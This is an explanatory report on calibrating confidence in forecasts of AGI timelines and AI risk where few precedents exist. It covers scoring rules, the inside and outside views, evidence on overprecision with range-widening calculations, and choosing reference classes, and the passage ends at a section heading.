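# Calibrating confidence in forecasts when few analogous past cases exist

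## What calibration means, and the inside and outside views

Calibration in forecasting is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. Meteorologists can check their calibration every day because they soon learn whether it rained. People who forecast the arrival of advanced artificial intelligence, or the harm it might do, have far less to go on. These events have few or no precedents, and well-informed people's estimates differ by large factors. Governments and companies still act on these forecasts, so it matters whether the forecasters are overconfident or underconfident.

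In February 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that he saw a 90% chance of reaching what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years. In the 2022 Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median estimate of the chance that humans will be extinct by 2100 was 1% among superforecasters (people with top records in earlier forecasting tournaments) and 6% among experts on the various risks, according to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. A weather forecaster who says 90% can check how often she was right on other days when she said 90%. Neither Amodei nor the tournament's forecasters can point to a set of similar past cases.

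### Calibration and resolution

The statistician Dawid, in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), defined calibration using rain forecasts. A forecaster is well calibrated if, in the long run, it rains on 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain, and the same holds for every other probability the forecaster uses. In a made-up example, three people forecast rain for the same 100 days, and it rains on 30 of them.

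| Forecaster | Stated chance of rain | Days with that forecast | Days it rained | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| B | 10% | 60 | 6 | 10% |
| B | 60% | 40 | 24 | 60% |
| C | 1% | 60 | 6 | 10% |
| C | 90% | 40 | 24 | 60% |

A and B are both perfectly calibrated, but A is useless to anyone deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Dawid made the same point about a forecaster who always quotes the long-run frequency of rain. B has resolution, the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones, which A lacks. C has the same resolution as B because it sorts the days in exactly the same way, but it is badly overconfident.

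C's fault is easier to correct. Anyone who has seen the table can read C's "90%" as 60% and C's "1%" as 10% to get B's forecasts. Statisticians have long suggested corrections of this kind, but they require such a table, and nobody has one for AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work).

### Scoring a forecast

Two standard formulas score a probability forecast against the outcome, and lower is better in both. The Brier score is (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The logarithmic score is −ln(q), where q is the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred.

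| Stated probability | Brier, if it happens | Brier, if not | Log, if it happens | Log, if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.105 | 2.303 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 1% | 0.980 | 0.0001 | 4.605 | 0.010 |
| 0.1% | 0.998 | 0.000001 | 6.908 | 0.001 |

Amodei's 90% forecast will get a Brier score of 0.01 if what he predicted happens by his deadline and 0.81 if it does not. A 50% forecast would get 0.25 either way.

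Forecasters get the best expected Brier or logarithmic score by announcing the probability they believe. For the Brier score, where lower is better, suppose a forecaster believes the chance is b but announces p. The expected score is b(1 − p)² + (1 − b)p², which equals b(1 − b) + (p − b)². The announcement doesn't affect the first term, and the second is zero only when p equals b, so announcing any other number makes the expected score worse.

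The Brier and logarithmic scores differ in how they treat near-certainty. Over the 100 days of rain forecasts, A averages a Brier score of 0.210, B 0.150 and C 0.191, so overconfident C still beats uninformative A. On the logarithmic score A averages 0.611, B 0.464 and C 0.675, which puts C last. The six wet days to which C gave a 1% chance of rain account for much of its logarithmic score. This difference between the scores matters little for rain but more for extinction, where the argument is often about whether a risk is 1% or 0.1%. Even if the event happens, those two forecasts get nearly the same Brier score (0.980 and 0.998), but their logarithmic scores are well apart (4.6 and 6.9).

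### What a single outcome can show

Calibration is a property of a collection of forecasts, although a single forecast can be scored. Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips illustrate this in *Calibration of probabilities* (1982). If someone gives a statement a probability of .7 and it proves false, that alone does not invalidate the .7, but if someone gives .7 to 10,000 independent statements and only 25 prove true, something is wrong.

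A single outcome can still provide some evidence about calibration. If we think it equally likely that a forecaster's 90% events happen 90% of the time or only 60%, then after one miss the odds are four to one that the forecaster is overconfident, because a miss is four times as likely in the second case (40% against 10%). When the forecast probabilities are small, one outcome usually provides very little evidence. On the superforecasters' median view, humanity has a 99% chance of surviving to 2100, and on the experts' it has a 94% chance, so survival would shift the odds between the two views by only about 5%. Extinction would be stronger evidence, but no one would be alive to use it. Even a large set of such forecasts helps less than one might hope. If someone makes 100 independent forecasts of 1%, the chance that none comes true is 37% if the real rate is 1% and 90% if it is 0.1%.

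The events used to assess calibration do not have to resemble one another. Dawid noted that calibration, unlike the definition of probability as a frequency, needs no repeated trials under constant conditions. A forecaster's record could therefore include an AGI forecast alongside bets on elections and chip prices. (Whether a one-off event can have a probability at all is a separate dispute, discussed later.) But a good record on those other questions may not be evidence that the AGI forecast is reliable. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models mostly drafted under human direction, argues that a forecaster may be well calibrated on short-term, precisely worded questions, such as whether an AI system will pass 90% on a named test by 2025, but poorly calibrated on long-term, vague ones, such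 as when machines will reach human-level general intelligence.

The doubt has some basis. Weather forecasters are well calibrated, and in *Intuitive Prediction* (1977) the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky attribute this to repetition and feedback. Forecasters see the same pattern of indicators many times and learn how often each kind of weather follows. Forecasters of AGI get plenty of feedback about AI, but none yet about AGI arriving. Asking them whether they feel calibrated doesn't help either. Dawid proved that a forecaster who updates day by day, in line with the laws of probability, must be certain of being well calibrated in the long run, however bad the record so far, a result Dawid regarded as an embarrassment for the theory.

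### The textbook that took eight years

Forecasters who can't tell from their own record how confident to be may be able to use the records of similar cases. The best-known example comes from *Beware the 'inside view'*, in which Daniel Kahneman describes a team he assembled in the 1970s to write a high-school curriculum and textbook on judgment and decision making for Israel's Ministry of Education. After about a year of Friday meetings, the team had a detailed syllabus, a couple of chapters and some trial lessons. Kahneman asked everyone to write down privately how long a finished draft would take. The guesses clustered around two years, ranging from one and a half to two and a half.

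Kahneman then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curriculum development, how other teams that had built a curriculum from scratch had fared from the same stage onward. Fox said that about 40% had never finished. Of those that did, he could think of none that had taken less than seven years or more than ten. He rated the present team slightly below average. Fox had known all this when he wrote down his own estimate, which was as optimistic as everyone else's.

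The team talked for a few minutes and carried on as before. The book took eight more years, by which time Kahneman had left the country and the project, and no school ever used it.

Kahneman and Amos Tversky named the two ways of forecasting in this story. The inside view is based on the details and causes of the case at hand, such as how many chapters remain, how fast the first two went, and how keen the team is. The outside view is based on the outcomes of a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to learn from. How often an outcome occurred in that class is its base rate, here 40% for failure. In their 1977 paper, they called the two views the internal and external approaches and explained why the internal one tends to produce schedules that are too short. A building is finished on time only if no delivery is late, no strike breaks out, the weather holds, and nothing else goes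 wrong. Each mishap is unlikely, but if ten independent mishaps each have a 5% chance, the chance of at least one is 40%. Nobody on Kahneman's team could have foreseen the particular divorces, illnesses and bureaucratic problems that slowed the book, but the outside view accounts for such troubles because the other teams' completion times already include delays from similar ones.

Amodei's 90% is a clear case of the inside view. He starts from a causal account of why AI training keeps working, then subtracts about 5% for the chance that war over Taiwan or turmoil inside several companies delays everything, and another 5% for doubt about tasks whose results are hard to verify, such as writing a novel. Kahneman and Tversky's builder reasons the same way when he lists what might go wrong. This alone does not make 90% too high, but it means the estimate omits obstacles Amodei has not thought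 of, unless his two allowances happen to cover them.

Kahneman called the accuracy of Fox's figures a fluke that should not count as evidence for the outside view, and said the survey behind them, which relied on one man's memory, fell short of scientific standards. He claimed only that, with a well-chosen reference class, the outside view shows roughly where the answer lies, and sometimes shows that the inside view is far off. The forecaster then adjusts this starting point for what is special about the case. Kahneman and Tversky's 1977 paper sets out a procedure for that adjustment, which this report discusses later, alongside building detailed models.

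### What the outside view needs

Fox's answer was useful because he could think of quite a few teams, they had attempted much the same task and presumably met much the same obstacles, and he knew how each had ended. Next-day temperature forecasts meet all three conditions far better, because there are thousands of past cases, the physics is the same each time, and a thermometer measures each outcome.

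AGI fails the first condition if the class has to consist of earlier arrivals of AGI. A forecaster can widen the class to include other large technological changes, but then the second condition becomes harder to meet, since what delayed the steam engine may have little to do with what delays a computer program. The third condition is poorly met too. Sarma and colleagues observe that most past predictions about AI were informal, with vague targets, and that nobody tracked them systematically. Even now, Amodei's "country of geniuses" and other people's AGI are different targets, so a forecaster could be right about one and wrong about the other.

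A catastrophe caused by AI is even harder to forecast from past cases, because no one has a record of what happened to civilisations that built machines more capable than themselves. Human extinction poses a further problem, because anyone alive to check the record will find no cases of it, whether the risk so far has been high or low.

Kahneman and Tversky noted this limit from the start, writing that many prediction problems are "essentially unique", with little or no relevant information about similar cases. One of their examples was predicting the date of an effective cure for leukemia. For these problems, the expert has only the particulars to go on. For other long-range questions, they proposed using a related class of cases. For example, a forecaster could estimate England's share of the world market in a transport technology that did not yet exist by starting from England's current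 shares across many advanced technologies and adjusting for the trend.

People disagree about how far such borrowing can stretch. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, objects in LessWrong's entry on the *outside view* that the supporting experiments used new cases very like the old ones. One year's Christmas shopping resembles the last far more than the invention of the Internet resembles the invention of agriculture. Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, argue that decision makers strongly tend to see their problems as unique, and so neglect the statistics of the past. The textbook team surely saw its project that way. In strategy+business' *Looking Outside A Fresh Approach to Project Management*, a researcher argues that the outside view helps most with non-routine ventures, but concedes that the right class is harder to choose for "new and unfamiliar technologies".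 Yudkowsky's objection seems right about the evidence, since success with shopping and textbooks does not establish that the method works for AGI. But it doesn't justify skipping the search for comparisons, because people report feeling that their case is unique in ordinary cases too.

### Confidence in a date and confidence in an event

Confidence can mean two things, and forecasts about AI regularly confuse them. When the forecast is a quantity, such as a date, a narrower interval expresses more confidence. Kahneman and Tversky imagine two experts who each give a range that should contain a new textbook's sales with 98% probability. One says 3,000 to 25,000 copies and the other says 5,000 to 15,000, so the second is claiming to know more. Calibration applies to intervals as well. About 75% of a forecaster's 75% intervals should contain the true value, and a forecaster whose intervals contain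 it less often is overprecise.

A yes-or-no forecast is more confident the further its probability is from the base rate. A 50% chance of rain is a bold forecast in a desert where it rains one day in a hundred, even if it sounds noncommittal, and the forecaster should have evidence for it, such as clouds.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a spring 2026 survey in which AI experts estimated the chance that most members of their panel will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median estimate was 80%. Assuming this happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance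 by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. They were fairly confident in the event but had very little confidence in its date, since the middle half of the distribution spans 26 years.

A reader who takes "median 2050" to mean a 50% chance by 2050 has dropped the 80%. Multiplying it back in gives about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which puts the even-odds date in the late 2050s. (This is rough, because the median expert on one question need not be the median expert on the other.)

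A forecast of "90% by 2035" for AGI leaves only 10% for every later date and for never, so it requires both near-certainty that AGI will arrive at all and confidence in a narrow range of dates. How bold it is as a yes-or-no forecast depends on the starting probability. Moving to 90% from a base rate of 80% would be a small step, but moving from 5% would mean multiplying the odds by 171. Forecasters can get a starting probability for next-day rain from past records, but they have to choose one for AGI. Two people who interpret all the later evidence in the same way can therefore still end up far apart because they chose different starting points.

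## How overconfident forecasters are, and how much wider their ranges should be

AGI forecasters have no table of past AGI forecasts to correct themselves by, but psychologists and economists have spent decades comparing how sure people are with how often they are right. Depending on the kind of question, their results suggest anything from barely widening a range that feels about right to making it about four times as wide. A forecaster therefore has to decide which studies most resemble a forecast about AI.

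### Three meanings of overconfidence

In *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008), Moore and Healy separate three errors that researchers had often treated as one. A student who thinks she got five quiz questions right when she got three shows overestimation, and one who wrongly thinks she beat most of the class shows overplacement. Overprecision means giving ranges that are too narrow.

These errors don't always go together. After a hard quiz, people tend to overestimate their own scores but believe they did worse than everyone else. After an easy one, both errors reverse. Overprecision is more persistent. Some ways of asking the question reduce it, but none made people underprecise in the research Moore and Healy reviewed.

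Overprecision is the main worry for AI timelines. A forecaster who is 90% sure that AGI will arrive between 2029 and 2033 may well be overprecise, and so may one who is 90% sure that it will arrive between 2070 and 2090.

### How often the ranges miss

In the usual test, people estimate a number, such as the length of the Nile, and give a range they are 90% sure contains it. Moore and Healy report that these ranges contain the right answer less than half the time. *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50% subjective probability ranges* (2025), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, describes an early experiment by Alpert and Raiffa in which only a third of the true values fell inside people's 50% ranges. Soll, Palley and colleagues say in *Overconfidence in probability distributions* that people put too much probability close to their favourite answer and too little on values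 far from it.

Specialists are also overconfident in their own subjects. Henrion and Fischhoff (1986), in *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants*, compared published values of quantities such as the speed of light with later, better ones. If the physicists had judged their errors correctly, about 2% of the true values would have fallen outside the 98% ranges. The figure was 7% for 306 estimates of particle properties, and it ranged from 7% to 57% across seven smaller sets of measurements, with a median of 14%. AGI forecasters can rely less than physicists on instruments, a theory of errors and rivals eager to correct them.

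The longest record comes from economists. Since 1968 the Survey of Professional Forecasters has asked them to assign probabilities to ranges of outcomes, such as growth of 1 to 2% or 2 to 3%. The Irish Times' *Professional forecasters can't forecast* (2024) describes a study of 16,559 of these forecasts. On average, the economists gave 53% to the range they thought most likely, but the outcome fell in that range only 23% of the time. When they gave a range 100%, they were right only two-thirds of the time. They missed in both directions, so neither optimism nor pessimism explains the errors. Experienced forecasters were right more often but also more confident, which cancelled the benefit.

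Forecasters in other professions also appear overconfident. Carrier Management (2013) reports that finance executives gave ranges that were far too narrow in more than 13,300 forecasts of the US stock market a year ahead. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, analysed over 60,000 judgments by about 2,000 national security officials from NATO allies and partners, and found them overwhelmingly overconfident.

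The COVID-19 pandemic is more like AI, because experts had few similar cases to learn from. They gave 75% ranges for four quantities, including infections and deaths by the end of the year. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* reports that fewer than half of the outcomes fell inside these ranges. Even the most numerate laypeople did worse. This evidence is limited because all four quantities belong to one pandemic, so a single bad surprise could push them all out of range.

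### From a miss rate to a widening factor

If we assume that errors follow a normal distribution centred on the forecaster's best guess, we can use the miss rate to calculate how much wider the ranges should be. For example, 90% ranges that contain the truth only 50% of the time should be about 2.4 times as wide.

1. The middle 90% of a normal distribution extends 1.645 standard deviations either side of the centre. The forecaster's range therefore implies a standard deviation equal to its half-width divided by 1.645.
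2. The range really covers the middle 50%, which extends only 0.674 standard deviations either side. The true standard deviation is therefore the same half-width divided by 0.674.
3. The true standard deviation is larger than the implied one by a factor of 1.645/0.674, or about 2.4.
4. To contain the truth 90% of the time, the range should be about 2.4 times as wide.

The economists' figures give nearly the same answer. The middle 53% of a normal distribution extends 0.72 standard deviations either side of the mean and the middle 23% extends 0.29, so the economists' ranges should be about 2.5 times as wide.

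*Are Professional Forecasters Overconfident?* (Liberty Street Economics, New York Fed, 2024) used the same survey to measure overconfidence more directly. It estimated each economist's stated uncertainty about growth and inflation from 1982 to 2022, then divided the squared forecast errors by the stated variance. This ratio would average 1 for a well-calibrated group, but it was between two and four for forecasts one to two years ahead. Because both quantities are squared, the forecasters' ranges would need to be wider by the square root of the ratio, or 1.4 to 2 times as wide.

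| Forecasts | Stated confidence | Truth inside the range | Widening factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpert and Raiffa's experiment | 50% | 33% | 1.6 |
| Experiments with 90% ranges | 90% | under 50% | over 2.4 |
| COVID-19 experts | 75% | under 50% | over 1.7 |
| Particle properties | 98% | 93% | 1.3 |
| Other physical measurements (median set) | 98% | 86% | 1.6 |
| Economists' favourite ranges | 53% | 23% | 2.5 |
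| Economists, one to two years ahead | n/a | n/a | 1.4 to 2 |

The estimates in the last two rows differ, although both come from the same survey. The 2.5 figure comes from treating the range each economist considers most likely as centred on their best guess, but the survey fixes the ranges in advance, so the best guess may be near an edge. The calculation also treats the average economist as typical, although some report more than twice as much uncertainty as others. The New York Fed's method avoids both problems, so its lower figures are probably the better guide, but they are imprecise. For inflation, the data at every horizon are compatible with no overconfidence.

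The New York Fed's estimates also change with the horizon. For forecasts less than a year ahead, the ratio was below 1, so the economists were slightly too cautious. They were overconfident only at longer horizons, and for growth the evidence is clear only beyond six quarters. AI timelines run for decades, and nobody knows whether the ratio keeps growing over that long.

### When large errors are common

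People's 98% ranges seem to need more widening than their 50% ranges. In experiments, 20 to 45% of true values typically fall outside people's 98% ranges, which implies widening them by a factor of 1.8 to 3.1, more than Alpert and Raiffa's 50% ranges needed. Both ranges would need the same widening if people simply understated a normal standard deviation by a constant factor, but very large errors are more common than a normal distribution allows.

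Shlyakhter (1994), in *Uncertainty Estimates in Scientific Models*, found the same pattern in real projections. He compared the United Nations' 1972 population projections for 133 countries with the 1985 figures, and US energy projections with what happened in 1990. The projections had low, middle and high values, and he assumed that the low-to-high range was meant to contain the true value 68% of the time.

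Shlyakhter attributes this to forecasters misjudging their own standard deviation, by a little in some cases and a lot in others. Mixing normal distributions of different widths produces a distribution with fat tails, in which extreme errors are much more frequent. On the curve that fits the population and energy data, the chance of an error larger than three stated standard deviations is about one in three, compared with 0.3% under a normal distribution. A 95% range would have to be about four times as wide on this curve, and about twice as wide on the one that fits physical measurements. Even four times may be too narrow, because Shlyakhter left out the most extreme errors, which included about a quarter of the energy projections.

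Bailey (2016) also found that disagreements between scientific measurements of the same quantity don't follow a normal distribution. A forecaster should therefore widen the outer limits of a range by more than the middle. Multiplying the width of the range can't correct the forecasts of economists who gave 100% to one range, because a 100% range under a normal distribution is already infinitely wide. They have to move some of the probability outside the range.

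### Widening a range of dates

Widening a range of dates takes more care, because AGI can't arrive before the forecast is made and might arrive very late. Suppose a forecaster's median wait for AGI is 10 years, with a 90% range of 5 to 20 years. Multiplying the distances from the median by 2.44 gives a range of −2 to 34 years, which starts in the past.

Working with ratios avoids this. The original limits are half and twice the median. On a logarithmic scale, widening the range by a factor of 2.44 means replacing that 2 with 2 to the power 2.44, or about 5.4. The new limits are 10 divided by 5.4 and 10 multiplied by 5.4, or about 2 and 54 years. The upper limit is 20 years later than under the first method, so the choice of scale matters nearly as much as the factor.

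Widening the range also raises the probability of early dates. If the forecaster's distribution is lognormal, the chance of AGI within 20 years falls from 95% to 75%, but the chance within two years rises from less than one in ten thousand to about 6%. Anyone who criticises a timeline as too precise should accept both changes or give a separate reason for ruling out the early dates.

The same correction works on a single probability. A date by which the forecaster gives AGI a 90% chance lies 1.28 standard deviations above the median. Dividing 1.28 by the widening factor of 2.44 gives 0.53, which corresponds to a 70% chance. The corrected probability is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p)/k), where p is the stated probability, k is the widening factor and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The calculation holds the median fixed, so it doesn't help a forecaster whose dates are all too early, as the textbook team's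 were. It also applies only if AGI eventually arrives.

### A tournament with little overconfidence

The best evidence against a large correction for overconfidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, a team that Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers ran in a forecasting tournament for IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, analysed 494,552 forecasts by 2,860 volunteers on 344 questions, such as whether the UN would recognise a Palestinian state by a given date. On average, the volunteers were 65.4% sure of the outcome they thought most likely, and they were right 63.3% of the time. The analysis excluded the project's superforecasters, a group selected for their accuracy, from the second and third years, so they don't explain the result.

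The project assigned people at random to work alone or in online teams of about 15, and to take or skip an hour of training. The training told them to look at how often similar events had happened, average several opinions, use statistical models where they could, and watch for biases, including both overconfidence and excessive caution. (Rounding explains small mismatches in the table.)

| Forecasters | Average confidence | Correct | Overconfidence, in points |
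|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 |
| Alone, trained | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 |
| In a team, untrained | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 |
| In a team, trained | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 |

An hour's training halved the overconfidence of people working alone, and the effect lasted the whole forecasting year. But across all the groups, forecasters said they were certain in 7.8% of their forecasts, and only 84% of those came true.

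It is unclear which part of the training helped. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, written for the research group AI Impacts, notes that trained forecasters labelled their explanations with the principles they had used. Of these principles, only the use of comparison classes (the outside view) correlated with significantly better forecasts, and this may simply be because better forecasters were more willing to look for comparisons.

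These results conflict less with the studies of ranges than they seem to. Most of the tournament's questions were about whether something would happen, and people can be well calibrated on such questions but still give numerical ranges that are much too narrow. The questions also stayed open for only 114 days on average, and the forecasters received regular scores.

The political experts in Tetlock's earlier study had none of these advantages. Moore and colleagues report that those experts were overconfident by 12 points on average, and by more than 20 when they forecast long-term outcomes in their own field. People forecasting short-term outcomes outside their field were overconfident by about 3 points. AI researchers who forecast AGI are making long-term forecasts in their own field, usually without scores.

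The choice of precedent makes a large difference. A stated 90% becomes 88% with the tournament's correction of about 2 points, but 70% with the long-term experts' 20 points. The widening factor of 2.44 also gives 70%, though the match is partly luck, because 20 points is an average over forecasts at many levels of confidence. For an expert with no record on long-range questions, 70% seems the better starting point.

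Kokotajlo is more hopeful about the tournament. He accepts that it doesn't directly show anything about forecasting advanced AI, and that geopolitics seems much harder to predict five or ten years out than two. But he points out that the questions were varied and that people who did well on some tended to do well on others, which suggests a general skill. This argument is partly convincing, especially for the habit of looking up comparison cases, but a forecaster who is generally good at ranking events by likelihood can still be too confident about all of them.

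### How much is a statistical artefact?

Some researchers, including Moore and Healy, argue that people who reason well can still look overconfident. Suppose students expect to score 5 out of 10 on a quiz that turns out to be hard, and everyone scores 2. A student has only an imperfect impression of how she did, so she sensibly combines it with her earlier expectation. If that expectation gets a fifth of the weight, she estimates her score at 2.6. She knows even less about how her classmates did, so for them the expectation gets two-fifths of the weight, and she estimates their average at 3.2. She has overestimated her own score and placed herself below the others, without any bias. On an easy quiz where everyone scores 9, the same weights give 8.2 for herself and 7.4 for the others, so she underestimates her own score and places herself above them.

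This explains much of the confusing evidence on overestimation and overplacement. It doesn't explain overprecision, because a student who reasons this way also knows how uncertain her estimate is, so her 90% ranges should contain her true score 90% of the time.

Random error in the width of ranges, however, can make them seem too narrow even when their average width is right. Suppose half of a forecaster's 90% ranges are half as wide as they should be and the rest are one and a half times as wide. With normal errors, the narrow ranges contain the truth 59% of the time and the wide ones 99%, for an average of 79%. It would take a much larger distortion to make 90% ranges contain the truth less than half the time.

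Another objection is that researchers who pick tricky questions will find more overconfidence. Overconfidence is greatest on hard questions and shrinks or reverses on easy ones, a pattern called the hard-easy effect. Moore and colleagues cite evidence that overconfidence shrinks as tasks more closely resemble everyday judgments, though other researchers maintain that it doesn't disappear. The tournament's volunteers did well even though IARPA had chosen questions that were hard to call, so difficulty alone doesn't guarantee poor forecasts.

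The hard-easy effect is a fair reason to doubt that people are overconfident by a fixed amount in ordinary life. But it gives AI forecasters little reason to think they are well calibrated, because predicting when AGI will arrive is hard by any standard. The economists and physicists were also answering questions from their own work, not questions a psychologist had picked to trick them.

### Remedies, and whether they carry over

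Moore and colleagues describe two studies in which training with feedback reduced overconfidence, but the benefit faded with time and carried over only partly to other tasks. In the first, from 1980, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff gave people 45 minutes of training followed by 22 one-hour test sessions. The later study used six two-hour sessions.

*Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) cites earlier findings that people don't become better calibrated by learning whether they were right or by being scored with a formula. The training that has worked usually combines instruction with personal feedback comparing a person's confidence with their hit rate. Making that comparison often takes 100 or more judgments, and a forecaster can't collect 100 settled forecasts about the arrival of AGI.

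The same paper reports an experiment in which 300 novices judged whether images of white blood cells showed possible cancer. They started with 100 images and learned the right answer after each. They were right about 70% of the time, yet nearly half the probabilities they gave were either 10% or lower or 90% or higher. Each person then practised alongside an AI classifier that was 94% accurate. One group saw cautious probabilities from the classifier, another saw probabilities that matched its high accuracy, and a third saw only its classifications.

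In a final test without the AI, only the first group had become better calibrated. According to the paper's fitted curve, events they gave a 90% chance happened roughly 65% of the time at the start and 77% at the end. They seem mostly to have learned to be more cautious overall. The final test used the same kind of image, so the experiment can't show whether they would be more cautious about anything else.

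The tournament's training carried over to many political subjects, but its forecasters kept getting scores. Moore and colleagues suspect that the scores helped, but they can't be sure, because calibration was good from the start and did not improve with years of experience. *Overprecision increases subsequent surprise* interprets the persistence of overprecision as a sign that even frequent feedback doesn't fully correct it. Friedman found that very brief training appeared to help the security officials, but this is little evidence that it would help with forecasts that resolve decades later.

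Forecasters don't need feedback to consider why they might be wrong. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Reasons for Confidence*, found that people answering general-knowledge questions became better calibrated when they wrote down reasons their chosen answer might be wrong. According to Kokotajlo, superforecasters do something similar in groups by appointing a "red team" to argue against the majority view. Writing down objections takes little effort and can be done for any subject, but forecasters can only write down the objections they think of.

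A third remedy asks people to divide their probability among all the possible ranges instead of naming one. Earlier experiments found that this reduced overconfidence, and the tournament's forms used it. Hu and Simmons (2019) expected to confirm the benefit in *Do Belief Distributions Reduce Overconfidence?*, but found that people who spread their probability over the possible outcomes of sports games, or over other participants' preferences, usually became more confident in their predictions, apparently because the exercise reinforced what they already believed. Forecasters in the economists' survey, which uses the same format, were also overprecise. Dividing up the probability is still worthwhile for timelines because it makes forecasters put a number on late dates, but it won't necessarily reduce their overconfidence.

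None of these remedies has been shown to improve forecasts decades ahead, so it makes sense to also correct the numbers afterwards. Widening the range by a factor of about two is a reasonable default for the middle of a timeline, since most of the estimates fall between 1.4 and 2.5, but the outer limits need a larger factor. In the spring 2026 survey, the AI experts' middle-half range for AGI, if it arrives before 2100, was 2039 to 2065. Doubling its width on the logarithmic scale would give roughly 2033 to 2089. That would be too wide if the experts had already allowed for overconfidence, and we can't tell from their published medians whether they had.

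## Choosing the past cases to compare with

Past cases may help correct a forecast whose centre is wrong, which widening its range can't do. Kahneman had little trouble deciding which teams to compare his own with, but a forecaster of AI risk has to choose between comparisons as different as asteroid strikes, new medicines and the arrival of humans in Australia. That choice can change the forecast more than a thousandfold.

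### One case, many classes

In 1876 the logician John Venn considered the chance that John Smith, a fifty-year-old Englishman with consumption (tuberculosis), would live to sixty-one. The estimate is much lower when based on records of people with consumption than on records of fifty-year-old Englishmen. Smith belongs to both groups and to countless others, because anything has an unlimited number of properties. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach later named this the problem of the reference class.

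Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. When two classes overlap and give different answers, he thought no formula could choose between them and the investigator should collect data on cases that belong to both. If the classes are Englishmen and people with consumption, an insurer could collect data on Englishmen with consumption. AGI may be both a new technology and a newcomer more capable than the species already here, but no past case is both.

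Treating a probability as a personal degree of belief doesn't remove the difficulty. In 2007 the philosopher Alan Hájek argued that the problem affects every account of probability that offers real guidance, because a believer still has to decide which frequencies should shape the belief. He concluded that probabilities are always relative to some condition. This gives forecasters a reason to state the class of past cases along with the number. "4%, judging by earlier inventions" and "0.005%, judging by known threats to humanity" don't contradict each other, although anyone who has to act on them will still want a single figure.

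### Many loose cases or a few close ones

Narrowing a class makes its members more like the present case but leaves fewer of them. Suppose a city wants to know the chance that its planned tram line will be abandoned before it opens. It finds five close cases, whose true rate of abandonment equals the planned line's chance, and 100 looser ones, whose true rate differs from that chance by d. If a class has n members and a true rate of p, the expected squared error from using its observed rate as the estimate is d² + p(1 − p)/n. The first term comes from poor resemblance and the second from small numbers.

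The table assumes that p is about 20% and that d is 10 percentage points, in a direction the city doesn't know.

| Estimate | Typical error (root mean square) |
|---|---|
| Five close cases | 18 points |
| 100 looser cases | 11 points |
| Average, with 27% of the weight on the close cases | 9 points |

The five close cases give a better estimate than the 100 looser ones only if d is more than about 17 points. With 20 close cases, the threshold falls to 8 points. The weighted average gives a better estimate than either class alone, so it makes sense not to spend too long arguing over which class is right.

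The city could estimate d by checking how well the looser cases would have predicted earlier tram lines. Nobody can do this for AGI, so a forecaster has to give causal reasons for thinking a class is a good match. One proposed solution to Reichenbach's problem is to match cases only on the features that affect the outcome. Thousands of past sales confirm that the number of bathrooms affects a house's price and the owner's eye colour doesn't. For AI, people disagree about which features affect the outcome.

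### Projects that feel unique

Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies why large projects overrun, turned the outside view into a routine for planners called reference class forecasting. The planner chooses a class of finished projects, works out how far each one exceeded its estimate, and adjusts the new estimate accordingly. Planners make this adjustment even if they think their project is different. Project managers often reject every comparison for that reason, as do some other forecasters. In 2004 Flyvbjerg and the consultancy COWI applied the method to British transport. From several dozen finished rail projects, they concluded that planners of a new railway should add 40% to their cost estimate to have an even chance of staying within the raised figure, and 57% to have an 80% chance. A £100 million estimate would become £140 million or £157 million.

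Planners resist this because of what Flyvbjerg calls uniqueness bias, the tendency to see one's own project as one of a kind. New projects often use non-standard technology and designs, and *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why* (2014) argues that this leads managers to overestimate how much their project differs from others. According to *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2022), the profession encourages the belief by teaching that projects are unique. Managers who believe this see little to learn from other projects and tend to underestimate the risks of their own.

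In *The Uniqueness Trap* (2025), Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues asked the managers of 219 projects to rate, from one to ten, how unusual their project was. Projects with higher ratings were more likely to exceed their budgets, and their overruns were more likely to be large. Across more than 1,300 IT projects, the researchers found no correlation between how unique a project seemed to its managers and how unique it actually was.

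The link with overruns doesn't prove that the belief causes them, since a manager whose project is going badly has a motive to call it exceptional. The missing correlation is more useful to an AI forecaster, because it suggests that feeling a situation is new is very poor evidence that it is. But IT projects are common and AGI has never been built, so AGI could be one of the few cases in which the feeling is right.

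*The Uniqueness Trap* recommends that managers who can't find a comparable project split theirs into components that have precedents. An AGI forecaster can do the same. AGI has no precedent, but power stations, chip factories and safety rules have recorded completion times. These times give base rates for parts of the forecast, and the forecaster then needs a model to combine them.

### Does listing analogies help?

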